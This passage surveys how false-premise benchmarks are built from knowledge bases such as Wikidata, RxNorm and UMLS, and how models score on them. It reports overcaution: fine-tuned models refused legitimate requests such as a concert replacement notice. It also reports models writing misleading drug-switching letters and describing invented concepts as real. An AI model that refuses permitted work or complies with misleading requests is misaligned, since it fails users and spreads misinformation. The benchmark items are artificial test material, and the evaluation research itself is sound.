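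A system can also predict completeness from indirect clues, such as whether a person is well known and whether the number of entries has stopped growing. Razniewski and colleagues describe one that combines such clues. It reached F1 scores of 90% to 100% on nine of ten relations. The exception was spouses, which is also one of the 37 relations in the safety-probe dataset.

### Facts about what is false

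Ideally, the knowledge base would explicitly record that a statement is false. For example, Wikidata can use a "no-value" entry to record that Angela Merkel has no children. A question about her eldest daughter's job would then be a safe false-premise item.

There are too few of these entries to build a broad test. Arnaout, Razniewski and colleagues (2021), in *Negative Statements Considered Useful*, counted about 135,000 in August 2021, and 53% of them belonged to two relations. One mostly marks geographical features in Antarctica that belong to no country, and the other marks works that aren't sequels.

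Deleted entries are another possible source of false premises, but few seem to be deleted because they were wrong. Arnaout and colleagues examined 1,000 statements about people that had disappeared from Wikidata within a year. More than 82% had disappeared because of rewording or reorganization. Another 15% were back a year later, so the deletions had probably been mistakes. Only 3% were real corrections, mostly minor ones such as changed birth dates.

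One method infers negatives from similar people. Several physicists comparable to Stephen Hawking won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and Hawking's entry doesn't list the prize, so the program infers that he didn't win it. "In what year did Stephen Hawking win the Nobel Prize in Physics?" would be a good test question because many people would believe the premise. But the inference assumes that the entries in the group are complete, so, like any closed-world rule, it can fail when an entry omits a fact, particularly for obscure people.

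### Checking by hand or by search

People can catch many errors that a program can't, but they need time and clear instructions. Zhu and colleagues reviewed their whole dataset by hand, but they describe correcting grammar and meaning, not checking that each premise is false. Looking up all 89,160 of their corrupted triples would take about 1,500 hours at one minute each.

*CoDEx* (Safavi and Koutra, 2020) gives some idea of how reliable human labels are. Safavi and Koutra used models to generate plausible additions to a knowledge graph extracted from Wikidata, then labelled each addition true or false themselves. Two other people labelled a sample of 100 and agreed with them 89.5% of the time on average. In 81% of the disagreements, Safavi and Koutra had chosen "true" and the other person "false", so they were more cautious than the other labellers about calling something false.

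However, the instructions themselves could produce wrong labels. Annotators had to mark "guitarist" as a false occupation for anyone known mainly for singing, even if that person also played the guitar. This rule is sensible for filling in an occupation field, but if a generator turned the triple into "When did she start playing the guitar?", the premise would be true.

Shafiei and colleagues had a second reviewer compare each question in MultiHoax with the relevant Wikipedia page. The reviewer could answer that the question contained false information, that it didn't, or "I cannot tell based on the provided information". The third option meant that reviewers didn't have to guess about unclear questions. The researchers reworked every question that the reviewer didn't mark as containing false information.

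A search system could do the checking more cheaply. Jiang and colleagues built one that searches Wikipedia first and then the wider web, and uses a language model to extract the answer. When people reviewed 105 of its answers, 89.5% accurately reflected the evidence it had found, though that evidence could be wrong or incomplete.

If a check of this kind is right 90% of the time, whether the premise is true or false, and 40% of the candidates have true premises, then out of 100 candidates, 54 of the 60 false premises and 4 of the 40 true ones would pass. The share of true premises would fall from 40% to 4 in 58, or about 7%, and six good items would be rejected. The actual result would probably be somewhat worse, because a fact that is missing from Wikidata is often hard to find elsewhere too.

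### Errors in the stored facts and the questions

So far we have assumed that the original triple is true. If it is false, the sound item, which is meant to have a true premise, has a false one, and a model that points this out will appear to be over-correcting.

Such errors seem fairly rare in the better knowledge bases. Nickel and colleagues cite estimates of 99% accuracy for Freebase and over 95% for YAGO2, which draws on Wikipedia. But some are strange. DBpedia, which also draws on Wikipedia, contained a triple that gave a man's occupation as Baghdad (Andrade, Mille and colleagues, 2026, *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation*).

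A type check on about 600,000 triples compared the types of each subject and object with the types that the relation expects. A city can't be an occupation, so a triple that lists Baghdad as someone's occupation fails. The check selected triples with 98% precision but lost about a quarter of the correct ones. It can't detect a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong city for someone's birthplace.

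Turning facts into questions seems to add many more errors. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1,000 questions and answers from 16 question sets based on knowledge graphs. On average, only 57% were correct. The sets ranged from 20% to 98.7%, but most were judged on a sample of 60 questions, which gives a margin of error of around 12 points. In Dynamic-KGQA, a 2025 set in which language models wrote the questions from a knowledge graph, 45% were correct.

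These were ordinary questions, so the 57% is not an estimate of how many false premises are really false. But several of the faults would carry over to a false-premise test:

- The stored answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis is "2005".
- The president of Peru "now" is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016.
- A question about an American actress accepts only Lindsay Lohan, although Barbra Streisand and Angelina Jolie fit the description equally well.
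- Another question is about what George Wilson does for a living, without indicating which George Wilson.

Zhang and colleagues then built a better set. A language model writes each question along with a database query for the answer, and a program runs the query on Wikidata and keeps the question if the results match. They found 96% of a sample of 300 to be accurate. This method would work well for the true-premise question in a minimal pair, since a query can confirm that Wikidata has New York City as Lennon's place of death. It wouldn't work as well for the false-premise question, because a query for Liverpool would return nothing, and a missing triple isn't enough to show that the premise is false.

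### The effect on scores

Let *e* be the share of false-premise items whose premises are in fact true. Let *d* be the rate at which a model corrects premises that really are false, and *f* the rate at which it "corrects" true ones. The grader trusts the labels and gives credit for every correction. A share 1 − *e* of the items work as intended and contribute (1 − *e*)*d* to the score. The mislabelled items contribute *ef*, so the total is

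score = (1 − *e*)*d* + *ef*.

With *e* = 0.4, *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the score is 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58. A model that catches 90% of false premises would appear to catch 58%. Even a perfect model, with *d* = 1 and *f* = 0, would score 0.6.

The loss is *e*(*d* − *f*), so models that are better at telling true premises from false ones lose more, and this can change the ranking. The table compares the model above with a less accurate one that objects to half of all true premises, and with one that objects to everything.

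| Model | *d* | *f* | Score if *e* = 0 | *e* = 0.07 | *e* = 0.2 | *e* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Suspicious | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Objects to everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The careful model scores higher than the suspicious one when all the labels are right, and also when 7% are wrong. They tie when 20% are wrong, and above that the suspicious model scores higher. Adding questions with true premises would identify the model that objects to everything, but it wouldn't correct the other two scores.

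Missing facts have distorted scores in this way in a related field, where models predict missing links in knowledge graphs. *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption* (Yang, Lin and Zhang, 2022) gives the example of a test query about which sports were part of the 1956 Summer Olympics. The two test answers were swimming and sailing. The model scored 20% because it ranked four other sports above them, including boxing and water polo, but all four were also part of the Games. With the missing answers added, its score rose to 82%. The paper also shows mathematically that when enough facts are missing, a stronger model can score lower than a weaker one.

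Researchers who know *e* and *f* can calculate the true rate, *d* = (score − *ef*)/(1 − *e*). For the careful model, this is (0.58 − 0.04)/0.6 = 0.9. They can estimate *e* by checking a random sample of the false-premise items by hand, and *f* from the model's answers to sound items. With 300 checked items and an error rate near 10%, the estimate of *e* would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points. The estimate of *f* is less reliable because sound items come from facts in Wikidata, while many mislabelled items come from facts missing from it. The missing facts are probably more obscure, so a model may reject them more often.

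## Which generated premises are hardest for a model to reject?

Designers who use a knowledge graph to set difficulty expect models to struggle most with false names that are close to the subject in the graph or similar to the true name. One large test supported this expectation, but a later one found nearly the opposite.

### Six replacements for New York City

Zhu and colleagues compared six kinds of replacement. In the table, "nearby" means within five steps of the subject and "distant" means further away. The Liverpool and *Mona Lisa* examples are theirs, and the other four are made up to illustrate the rules. The scores are average accuracies on questions about films, plays and other works of art.

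| Kind of replacement | Example | Yes/no questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby, same type | Liverpool | 0.698 | 0.480 |
| Nearby, different type | Yoko Ono, Lennon's wife | 0.829 | 0.482 |
| Distant, same type | Ulaanbaatar, a city with no obvious link to Lennon | 0.781 | 0.529 |
| Distant, different type | The *Mona Lisa* | 0.879 | 0.549 |
| Distant, same relation | Missolonghi, where Lord Byron died | 0.738 | 0.490 |
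| Distant, different relation | Basque, which is a language and nobody's place of death | 0.867 | 0.550 |

On yes/no questions, the models correctly answered "no" 69.8% of the time when the false object was nearby and of the same type, and 87.9% when it was distant and of a different type. Changing the type raised accuracy more (by 10 to 13 points) than moving the object further away did (by 5 to 8 points).

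The ten models date from 2023 and 2024, so their absolute scores are weak evidence about current systems. But even the strongest, GPT-4, showed the pattern clearly, getting 12.6% of the nearby, same-type art questions wrong and only 1.2% of the distant, different-type ones. If newer models behave similarly, they would all score nearly perfectly on a test full of absurd premises.

It is less clear whether a shared type or a shared relation makes a distant object more confusing. Zhu and colleagues write that a shared type lowered accuracy more in art and a shared relation lowered it more for people and places, but their published scores show the reverse. In art, accuracy was 73.8% with a shared relation and 78.1% with a shared type. For people, it was 81.0% with a shared relation and 76.3% with a shared type.

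Some of the gradient could also come from wrong labels, since believable replacements are more likely to be accidentally true. On questions about people, GPT-4 scored 78.3% when the replacement was a nearby object of the same type and 98.8% when it was a distant object of a different type. It answered "no" to 28% of true statements about people. By the formula from the previous section, about 29% of the nearby items would have to be mislabelled to produce the whole difference. That seems high, but the relations for people include occupation and citizenship, which often have several right answers.

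### Why open questions flatten the gradient

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took only the yes/no test, so a fair comparison with open questions has to exclude them. On yes/no questions about art, the other eight models scored 66.3% when the false object was nearby and similar, and 86.1% when it was distant and different. On open questions about art, their scores rose only from 48.0% to 54.9%. Open-question scores rose more in the other two subject areas, from 47.6% to 65.3% for people and from 54.5% to 67.8% for places.

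In art, a nearby object of the wrong type was no easier to reject in an open question than one of the right type. Four of the eight models did worse with the wrong type; Llama 3 8B, for example, scored 55.6%, compared with 64.4% for the right type. The wording may be partly responsible. "Where in Yoko Ono did John Lennon die?" looks garbled, so a model might reasonably ignore the stray name and answer the question the user probably meant to ask.

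Zhu and colleagues conclude that models are worse at open questions than at yes/no questions. The raw scores support this for almost all the models, but a model can get half of the yes/no questions right by guessing, and guessing hardly helps with open ones. Suppose that a model recognizes a share *k* of the false statements and guesses on the rest, with "yes" and "no" equally likely. Its yes/no accuracy will be

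*k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = (1 + *k*)/2.

An accuracy of 66.3% then means that the model recognized only about 33% of the nearby, same-type falsehoods, less than the 48.0% it scored on open questions. For the distant, different-type falsehoods, the share is about 72%, well above the 54.9% for open questions. On this assumption, the models find open questions harder only when the falsehood is easy to recognize. The assumption is crude because some of these models strongly prefer one answer, but it shows how much the comparison depends on how guesses are treated.

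### A test where nonsense was harder to reject

Park and colleagues took 500 true Wikidata triples and made four false ones from each. In two of the four, they replaced the subject or the object with a random name, and in the other two, with a name that plays a similar role in Wikidata. Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote a sentence for every triple, true or false, in each of eight languages, which produced 20,000 sentences. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each sentence was true.

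The researchers used node2vec to measure how close the replacements were to the original names. This program takes random walks through a graph and gives each entity a list of numbers based on which entities appear near it on those walks, so entities with similar surroundings get similar numbers. By this measure, the "similar role" replacements were closer to the originals than the random ones were.

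In 59 of 80 comparisons, the models were at least as accurate on falsehoods with a plausible subject as on those with a random one, even though the closer names should have made the falsehoods harder to spot. This was true in all 16 comparisons for Gemini, which was about 6 points more accurate on the plausible falsehoods on average, and in 14 of 16 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In English, Llama rejected about 76% of the plausible falsehoods and 69.5% of the random ones. Mistral Nemo was no better on one type than the other, and results for the two Qwen3 models were mixed.

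The 80 comparisons are not fully independent, because they come from five models and two kinds of swap, with the same 500 facts repeated in eight languages. Still, Gemini's 16 out of 16 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Park and colleagues suggest that models judge statements by how familiar the combination of names is. Random combinations are unlike anything in the training data, so models respond to them erratically. The researchers didn't test this directly, and several other explanations are possible.

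The paper's table of swaps defines a plausible subject as one "sharing property P with same O". Read literally, this makes every plausible subject swap true. The program would replace Lennon, who died in New York City, with someone else who died there, and then label the result false. The definition of plausible object swaps has the same problem.

The program can't have worked this way, because it discarded any new triple that was already in Wikidata, which would have removed all of these. The results don't fit the literal reading either, since Gemini accepted 75% of the original true sentences in English but only about 13% of the plausible swaps. Most likely, the program drew names that have the same relation in some other triple, such as a person who died somewhere else. The plausible object swaps would then be much like the "same relation" swaps in the table above, so the two studies would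 disagree quite directly.

Some premises labelled false will happen to be true. These mislabelled items should be more common among the plausible swaps, and a good model would lose marks for correctly accepting them. Fixing the labels would probably widen the gap.

Four of the five models are small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, but size doesn't explain the result. Gemini is larger and showed the pattern most consistently, and most of the models that Zhu and colleagues tested were just as small.

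Unlike Zhu and colleagues, who kept only the facts that a model appeared to know, Park and colleagues kept everything, so many of their sentences must be about facts that the models didn't know. This makes the scores harder to interpret, but it doesn't by itself predict the reversal, because somebody who doesn't know where Lennon died can still tell that it wasn't in a painting.

The subject's obscurity could matter when the program swaps subjects, however. If the program replaces Lennon with an obscure village or asteroid, the model may know nothing about the new subject and would have to notice that the sentence makes no sense.

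Models could reply "unsure", which counted as wrong. This seems a natural reply to a nonsensical sentence, and it explains part of the result for some models. In a smaller Arabic trial, Gemini did better on plausible swaps than on implausible ones, by 4.3 points for subjects and 8.1 for objects. Without the "unsure" replies, these gaps shrink to 1.7 and 2.4 points. But Llama 3.1 almost never answered "unsure", so its reversal needs another explanation.

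Gemini wrote the test sentences and was also tested on them. A model may find its own sentences easier to judge, which could raise Gemini's scores overall but wouldn't explain why Llama also did better on plausible falsehoods. A bigger concern is that Gemini may have made the nonsensical triples less obviously false when it turned them into sentences. Zhu and colleagues only swapped names in finished questions, but Gemini had to write a new sentence for each corrupted triple. Asked for a grammatical sentence about Lennon dying in the *Mona Lisa*, a model might well write something vaguer. Reading a few hundred of the English sentences would be one way to check this.

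Of these explanations, the writing step and the "unsure" replies seem the most promising, but neither fully explains the result. For facts a model knows, Zhu and colleagues' gradient is the better guide, because they at least tried to screen for knowledge and kept the wording fixed. A designer still shouldn't assume that graph distance equals difficulty. It would be safer to test several models on a few hundred items of each kind.

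### The same falsehoods in other languages

The larger differences in Park and colleagues' results were between languages. Llama 3.1 rejected 55.6% of the plausible subject swaps in German but 29.4% in Korean and 29.8% in Japanese. Its scores on a standard multiple-choice exam were much closer, at 55.6% in German and 50.8% in Korean. Mistral Nemo's rejection rate also fell, from an average of 74.3% in five European languages other than English to 53.0% in Japanese.

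The researchers point out that Llama did slightly better on true sentences in Korean than in German, 88.4% against 85.4%. But a model that calls nearly everything true will do well on true sentences, so how often it accepts false ones matters too. In English, Llama accepted 80% of the true sentences and 24% of the plausible subject swaps, a difference of 56 points. In Korean, it accepted 88% and 71%, a difference of only 18. So Llama was more inclined to say "true" in Korean than in English, and much worse at telling true sentences from false ones.

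Qwen3-14B accepted only 21.6% of the true Korean sentences, so its high rejection rate for the false ones is weak evidence that it can tell true from false.

Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Korean or Japanese, which probably explains some of its poor results, but Mistral Nemo is supposed to support both. Llama also did badly in Arabic, where it rejected between 22% and 32% of the false sentences, depending on the kind of swap. Gemini had no comparable drop in any of these languages. Testing only in English would not reveal these failures, and Wikidata's labels make it fairly easy to produce the same item in other languages.

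### Concepts that don't exist

*PhantomBench*, from June 2026, tests models on 62,411 invented concepts instead of altered facts. About 36,900 are technical terms, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and about 25,500 are names of events, works and places, such as "Delta Air train crash". Of the 62,411 concepts, 28,347 come from a single collection of medical terms.

Even a name with no matches in the web-scale corpus can describe something real. The invented term "levamisole dermatitis" contains the name of a real drug that can cause skin reactions, so a model that explains the term from its parts may not be making anything up.

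The researchers asked six small models four kinds of question about every concept in the set. A judge model counted a reply as acceptance if it gave information about the concept as though it were real. On average, the models accepted 16.2% of the concepts in questions about existence, about 22% in "when" questions, about 29% in "where" questions, and 33.4% in questions about meaning.

These averages hide huge differences between models:

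| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% |

Google's Gemma 3 raises all the averages considerably. Without it, the averages for existence and meaning would be 10.2% and 22.8%. The higher rate for meaning doesn't depend on Gemma 3, because every model accepted more concepts when the question presupposed that they existed and asked what they meant.

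Presupposition only partly explains why models accept false premises, though. "When was it first identified?" also takes the concept's existence for granted, yet Llama 3.1 accepted fewer concepts when asked this than when asked directly whether they existed. A model can guess a concept's meaning from the words in its name, but the name doesn't supply a date. The grading may also understate how often models accept false premises in date questions. The researchers class a reply as abstention if it declines to give a date but still treats the concept as real, as in "this term didn't emerge on a specific date". By the definitions used here, that reply accepts the false premise.

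Larger and more specialized models weren't reliably better. On smaller samples of about 1,000 concepts each, the researchers found that:

- Llama 3 70B accepted 50.9% of the invented terms when asked what they meant, and the 8B version accepted 26.4%.
- Qwen 3 improved with size up to 14B, then got worse. The 14B version accepted 16.1% of the events, works and places when asked where, and the 32B version 43.1%.
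- Google's medical model MedGemma accepted 47.2% of invented medical terms, far fewer than the 90.1% for the general model it was compared with. BioMistral, another medical model, did worse than its general counterpart, as did a legal model.
- GPT-OSS 20B, set to low reasoning effort, accepted 4.1% of the terms when asked whether they existed and 54.8% when asked what they meant.

The last of these is the clearest case of a model that can spot a false premise when asked about it but usually doesn't when a question assumes it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, showed the same split on technical terms (2.8% and 35.0%) but not on events, works and places (29.3% and 28.6%). That model dates from 2025, and the percentages may not hold for its successors. The researchers also noticed that chatbots with web search often avoid the mistake, probably because the search finds nothing.

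A reply that counts as abstention can still be wrong. The researchers read 64 such replies and found invented or incorrect information in 11. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, Mistral 7B replied that it wasn't a widely known incident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport in 2017.

### Do invented concepts stand in for rare ones?

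Many users ask about rare diseases, minor court rulings and small towns, but testing models on these topics is hard because somebody has to know the right answers. *PhantomBench* presents evidence that invented concepts, such as "entermolecule chemistry", can take their place. The researchers collected real concepts that appear no more than 15 times in the corpus (rare) and others that appear at least 500 times (common). They then measured how often eight models abstained on each group, using the four kinds of question and separate sets for terms and entities, which gave 64 pairs of abstention rates.

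The rates for invented concepts correlated more strongly with those for rare concepts (0.755) than with those for common ones (0.322). They shared about 57% of their variation with the rates for rare concepts and 10% with the rates for common ones. Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts, tending to express uncertainty or suggest a similar name in roughly the same proportions.

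This is decent evidence that a designer can use invented concepts to find out which models flag unfamiliar concepts and which don't. It also suggests that the models are reacting to unfamiliarity, and mostly can't tell an invented concept from a rare one. The 64 pairs overlap heavily, though, because they come from just eight models.

A model that says "I can't find any such disease" is correct if the disease is invented, but unhelpful or even harmful if it is real and rare. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common real ones. A model that accepts few false premises may therefore also fail people with legitimate questions about obscure subjects.

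### Premises that take several steps to check

All the premises so far contain a name that a model could check directly. The MultiHoax question about the Iranian wrestler is harder to check because no single name in it is false. It doesn't mention 2016 or Rio, so a model has to work out which Games are meant before it can check the winner.

Errors accumulate when rejecting a premise takes more than one step. If a model identifies the right Games 90% of the time and names the winner correctly 80% of the time, it will get both right only 72% of the time, assuming the two are independent. It also has to check the premise without being asked to. A designer can therefore make a premise harder to reject by adding steps, even if each fact is well known, but this also makes it harder to tell why a model failed. Asking about each step separately would at least show whether the model could supply the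 facts it needed.

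## What have tests built from drug vocabularies found?

Missing facts are less of a problem for generators that use a drug vocabulary than for those that use Wikidata, because a drug vocabulary records which names refer to the same medicine. Chen and colleagues gave five models requests that treated two names for one drug, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen, as different drugs. All five models complied more than half the time. Other researchers have built tests from larger medical vocabularies, but those tests mostly measure recall, not how a model handles a false premise.

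### How RxNorm separates ingredients, brands and products

RxNorm has separate entries for several things that people loosely call "a drug". The National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Overview* uses Tylenol as one of its examples:

| Kind of entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Ingredient | Acetaminophen |
| Brand name | Tylenol |
| Generic product | Acetaminophen 325 MG Oral Tablet |
| Branded product | Acetaminophen 325 MG Oral Tablet [Tylenol] |

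A product's name consists of its ingredient, strength and dose form, and a branded product's name ends with the brand in brackets. Each entry has its own code, and named links connect the entries. For example, a "has tradename" link connects the generic acetaminophen tablet to the Tylenol tablet, forming a triple like those in Wikidata. A program can check whether Tylenol and acetaminophen are the same drug just by following that link.

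In the National Library of Medicine's *Appendix 5*, a brand name stands for "a family of products containing a specific active ingredient", so the name Tylenol identifies a substance but not a manufacturer or a full formula. RxNorm's product names leave out inactive ingredients such as dyes, and RxNorm includes the manufacturer only as extra information copied from some of its sources. These gaps matter when deciding whether a warning about one brand is false.

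The lookup is simple only for one-to-one pairs. An undated count by the National Library of Medicine gives 14,171 ingredient names and 11,431 brand names. These don't all pair one to one, because different companies can sell the same ingredient under different brands, and one product can combine several ingredients. "Tylenol Cold Relief", for instance, is a brand name in its own right. A user who wanted people to switch from a combined cold remedy to plain acetaminophen because of side effects could be right, since one of the other ingredients might be causing them. Chen and colleagues avoided such cases by using only one-to-one pairs.

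### Fifty requests for a misleading letter

The researchers ranked the drugs by how often their generic names appear in large collections of training text. They then chose 50 drugs from five bands of the ranking, starting at ranks 1 (the most common), 100, 200, 300 and 400.

For each drug, the researchers asked for a persuasive letter, such as one warning of new side effects from Tylenol and recommending acetaminophen instead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each reply one of four grades, depending on whether the model wrote the letter and whether it pointed out that the drugs are the same. As a check, two researchers independently graded 50 of the replies and agreed with each other on all 50.

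The five models tested were three from OpenAI and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. The same group had earlier found that all five could match these brand and generic names almost perfectly, so a model that wrote the letter could probably have identified the fact that made it misleading.

The table gives the number of refusals out of 50, first with the plain request and then with two hints added.

| Model | Plain request | With both hints |
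|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21 | 46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | At least 33, mostly without the right reason |

The three GPT models complied with every plain request, so for them it made no difference how common the drug was. Llama 3 70B did best, but it still complied with 29 of the 50. (A press summary, Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts*, gives 42% as the lowest rate of compliance. In the published paper, 42% is the share that Llama 3 70B refused, so it complied with 58%.)

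The first hint told the model it could refuse if it saw a logical flaw. On its own, this hint raised GPT-4o's refusals from 0 to 31 and GPT-4's from 0 to 32, but it hardly changed the Llama models' results. The second hint told the model to first recall how the brand and generic names are related. With both hints, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 94% of the requests and correctly explained why each time. The main change in Llama 3 8B was that its refusals without the right explanation rose from 1 to 33.

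The jump from 0 to 94% is strong evidence that GPT-4 and GPT-4o didn't fail for lack of knowledge, because neither hint gave them any pharmacology. But the recall hint nearly gives away the answer by pointing the model to the one relation that makes the request faulty. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this won't scale, because whoever writes the prompt has to know in advance which fact matters. Permission to refuse is a more realistic fix, because a company could put it in front of every request. It worked a little over 60% of the time for the two strongest GPT models.

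The researchers didn't report how models given these hints responded to legitimate requests for letters. Prompting a model to look for flaws may also lead it to find some that aren't there, so the 94% could come with wrongly refused requests that the test doesn't measure.

### Teaching small models to refuse

Chen and colleagues next tried to train the behaviour into GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B, so that neither would need hints. They took the plain requests for the 50 drug pairs in both directions and paired each of these 100 requests with the replies that three GPT models had written when given both hints. The resulting 300 examples make up PERSIST, a dataset that anyone can download. Training Llama on it took less than an hour, at an estimated cost of under $10.

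The researchers tried the trained models on 100 cancer drugs that weren't in the training data:

| Model | Refused before training | Refused after training | Right reason before | Right reason after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 100 | 5 | 79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30 | 99 | 0 | 70 |

The results were similar for performers, writers with pseudonyms, and places. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, *Wait, but Tylenol is Acetaminophen* (2024), a user says the Big Apple is too dangerous to visit and wants people to travel to New York City instead. The untrained GPT-4o-mini wrote a cheerful travel notice recommending Times Square and Central Park. The trained version pointed out that the Big Apple and New York City are the same place.

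So the models had learned more than a list of 50 drugs. But all of these test sets use the same template, in which something is wrong with X and people should use Y instead, where Y is another name for X. A model that refused every request to swap one thing for another would also score 100%. The share of refusals with the right reason (79% and 70%) is therefore a better measure of what the models learned than the refusal rate.

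There is some evidence that training made the models more likely to refuse any request that involves replacing one thing with another. The researchers also wrote 20 legitimate requests: ten about real drug recalls, five about imaginary concert cancellations and five about government announcements. The trained GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 of them and the trained Llama with 12. Both models complied with all ten drug recall requests, but GPT-4o-mini refused all five concert requests, four of which involved a replacement performer. When asked to announce that Selena Gomez would replace Miley Cyrus, it replied that the request seemed to have a logical flaw, because concerts take a lot of planning.

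The recall notices don't test for this problem, because the user only wanted to tell people about a recall, not to recommend a different product. The obvious control would be a minimal pair in which the user wants people to switch from Tylenol to ibuprofen, which really is a different drug. None of the 20 requests is like that, so these results don't show whether the trained models would help with an ordinary switch between medicines.

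Chen and colleagues conclude that training "did not lead to over-rejection", partly because the models gave reasonable explanations when they declined. This seems too generous. GPT-4o-mini refused a quarter of the 20 legitimate requests, and with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. The 2024 version of the paper counted all 20 replies as desired responses, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether a polite refusal of a legitimate request counts as a success. Llama had already refused four of the government announcements before training, so training accounts for only half of its eight refusals.

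The researchers also ran the trained models on ten standard benchmarks and found almost no loss in performance. This suggests that the models kept their general knowledge, but exams such as the US medical licensing tests don't measure how models respond to requests for concert notices.

### Would newer models still write the letter?

All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and nobody seems to have published the same test on models from 2025 or 2026. Repeating it would take little work, since there are only 100 requests and they are public.

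The closest recent evidence is *Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026), which studied how models, including GPT-5.5, respond when a user's question contains false information. It found that some models now push back, which seems to resolve part of the earlier concern. But their pushback was often indirect or mixed with other signals. This was more common in practical settings and when the prompt sounded authoritative. The pushback also did little to correct or prevent misconceptions among the participating crowdworkers.

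These questions came from people seeking information, so we can't infer from them whether a current model would write the Tylenol letter. But they are a reason to read the letters closely in a rerun. A newer model might write the whole letter and add a vague line about checking with a pharmacist, and a grader would then have to decide whether that line counts as pointing out the error.

### Is the request really illogical?

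Chen and colleagues reason that a model that correctly identifies Tylenol as acetaminophen should also identify the request as illogical. The two are the same drug, so they have the same side effects, and telling people to switch from one to the other is misinformation.

This is right about the active ingredient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a generic drug to have the same active ingredient, strength, dosage form and route of administration as the brand, but the inactive ingredients can differ. In the FDA's *Utilizing Generic Drug Awareness to Improve Patient Outcomes with Dr. Sarah Ibrahim*, Ibrahim gives colours and flavourings as examples, and adds that the agency won't approve a generic if the differences affect its safety or effectiveness. That judgement is about patients in general. The Lupus Foundation of America's *What is the difference between generic and brand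 name drugs?* warns that inactive ingredients may cause side effects in some people.

Manufacturing problems can also affect a single company's products. On 30 April 2010, McNeil Consumer Healthcare recalled liquid Tylenol for infants and children and several other products. According to I.M. Matters (2010), a publication of the American College of Physicians, some of the products may have contained too much active ingredient, some had inactive ingredients that might fail the company's own tests, and others may have contained tiny particles. The FDA told parents to stop using them and said that generic versions were not affected. This advice closely resembled the letter that Chen and colleagues treat as illogical.

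A warning against Tylenol that recommends acetaminophen doesn't contradict itself. It would be true if the problem lay in something that only Tylenol contains, or in how one company makes it. RxNorm can show that the two names share an active ingredient, but it can't rule out a brand-specific problem because it doesn't record dyes or factory conditions. Ruling one out depends on a missing fact, as with the Wikidata premises that the program couldn't verify.

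"Unsupported" is therefore a better description of the request than "illogical", but writing the letter still isn't acceptable. The 2010 recall was about defects in particular products for children, and the FDA considered serious harm unlikely. Most people would understand the letter to mean that someone had discovered a new side effect of Tylenol, which nobody had. They would also take it to mean that acetaminophen is a different and safer drug. Someone who believed that might take both and get a double dose.

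A good reply would explain that Tylenol's active ingredient is acetaminophen and ask what the problem is. If the problem were a bad batch or an allergy to a dye, the model could reasonably write the letter and give that reason in it. In that case, the best of the four grades could be the one for writing the letter while pointing out that the drugs are the same, and anyone who counted only refusals would miss it.

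The objection doesn't account for the results, however, because the researchers also ran the requests in reverse, so that acetaminophen has the new side effects and people should take Tylenol. That version is much harder to defend, since every Tylenol tablet contains acetaminophen. (A user could conceivably mean one company's generic version, but the request doesn't mention one.) The paper is a little confusing about which direction its main figures describe, because it presents the letter as a warning about the brand but labels the main results "generic-to-brand". The results were much the same in both directions, so the models must have complied with most of the requests that really were contradictory.

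A designer could remove the ambiguity by naming a side effect that the active ingredient is known to cause. For example, high doses of acetaminophen can damage the liver, so a letter recommending acetaminophen to people worried about liver damage from Tylenol would be wrong regardless of who made the tablets. The generator would need another source that links side effects to ingredients, because RxNorm doesn't record side effects.

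### True-or-false statements from a larger vocabulary

RxNorm covers only medicines. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) combines it with dozens of other medical vocabularies and has over 3.8 million concepts and 78 million relations. It is an obvious source of false premises about diseases, symptoms and treatments, but the tests built from it so far mostly require models to judge statements.

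Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fact or Guesswork?*, made 3,000 such statements. They used GPT-4o-mini to pick out the medical terms in existing sets of medical questions, then looked up the links for those terms in UMLS. A template turned each triple into a true statement, and a program made three false ones by replacing the object with random names of the same type. GPT-4o-mini classified as true the false statement that a multivitamin tablet contains Lipitor, a cholesterol drug.

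The researchers checked the false statements against their own collection of triples and found that fewer than 1% were in it. This is limited evidence that the rest are false, because the collection contains only the links they had retrieved and filtered for the chosen terms, and UMLS itself is incomplete. For example, one statement labelled false is that codeine is contraindicated for deep vein thrombosis, but a missing triple can't show that the statement is false.

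The scores also need some care. Three quarters of the statements are false, so a model that answered "false" every time would score 75%. The averages for several model families were below that:

| Models | Overall accuracy | True statements | False statements | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 83% | 69% | 88% | 78.5% |
| Claude 3 | 77% | 78% | 77% | 77.5% |
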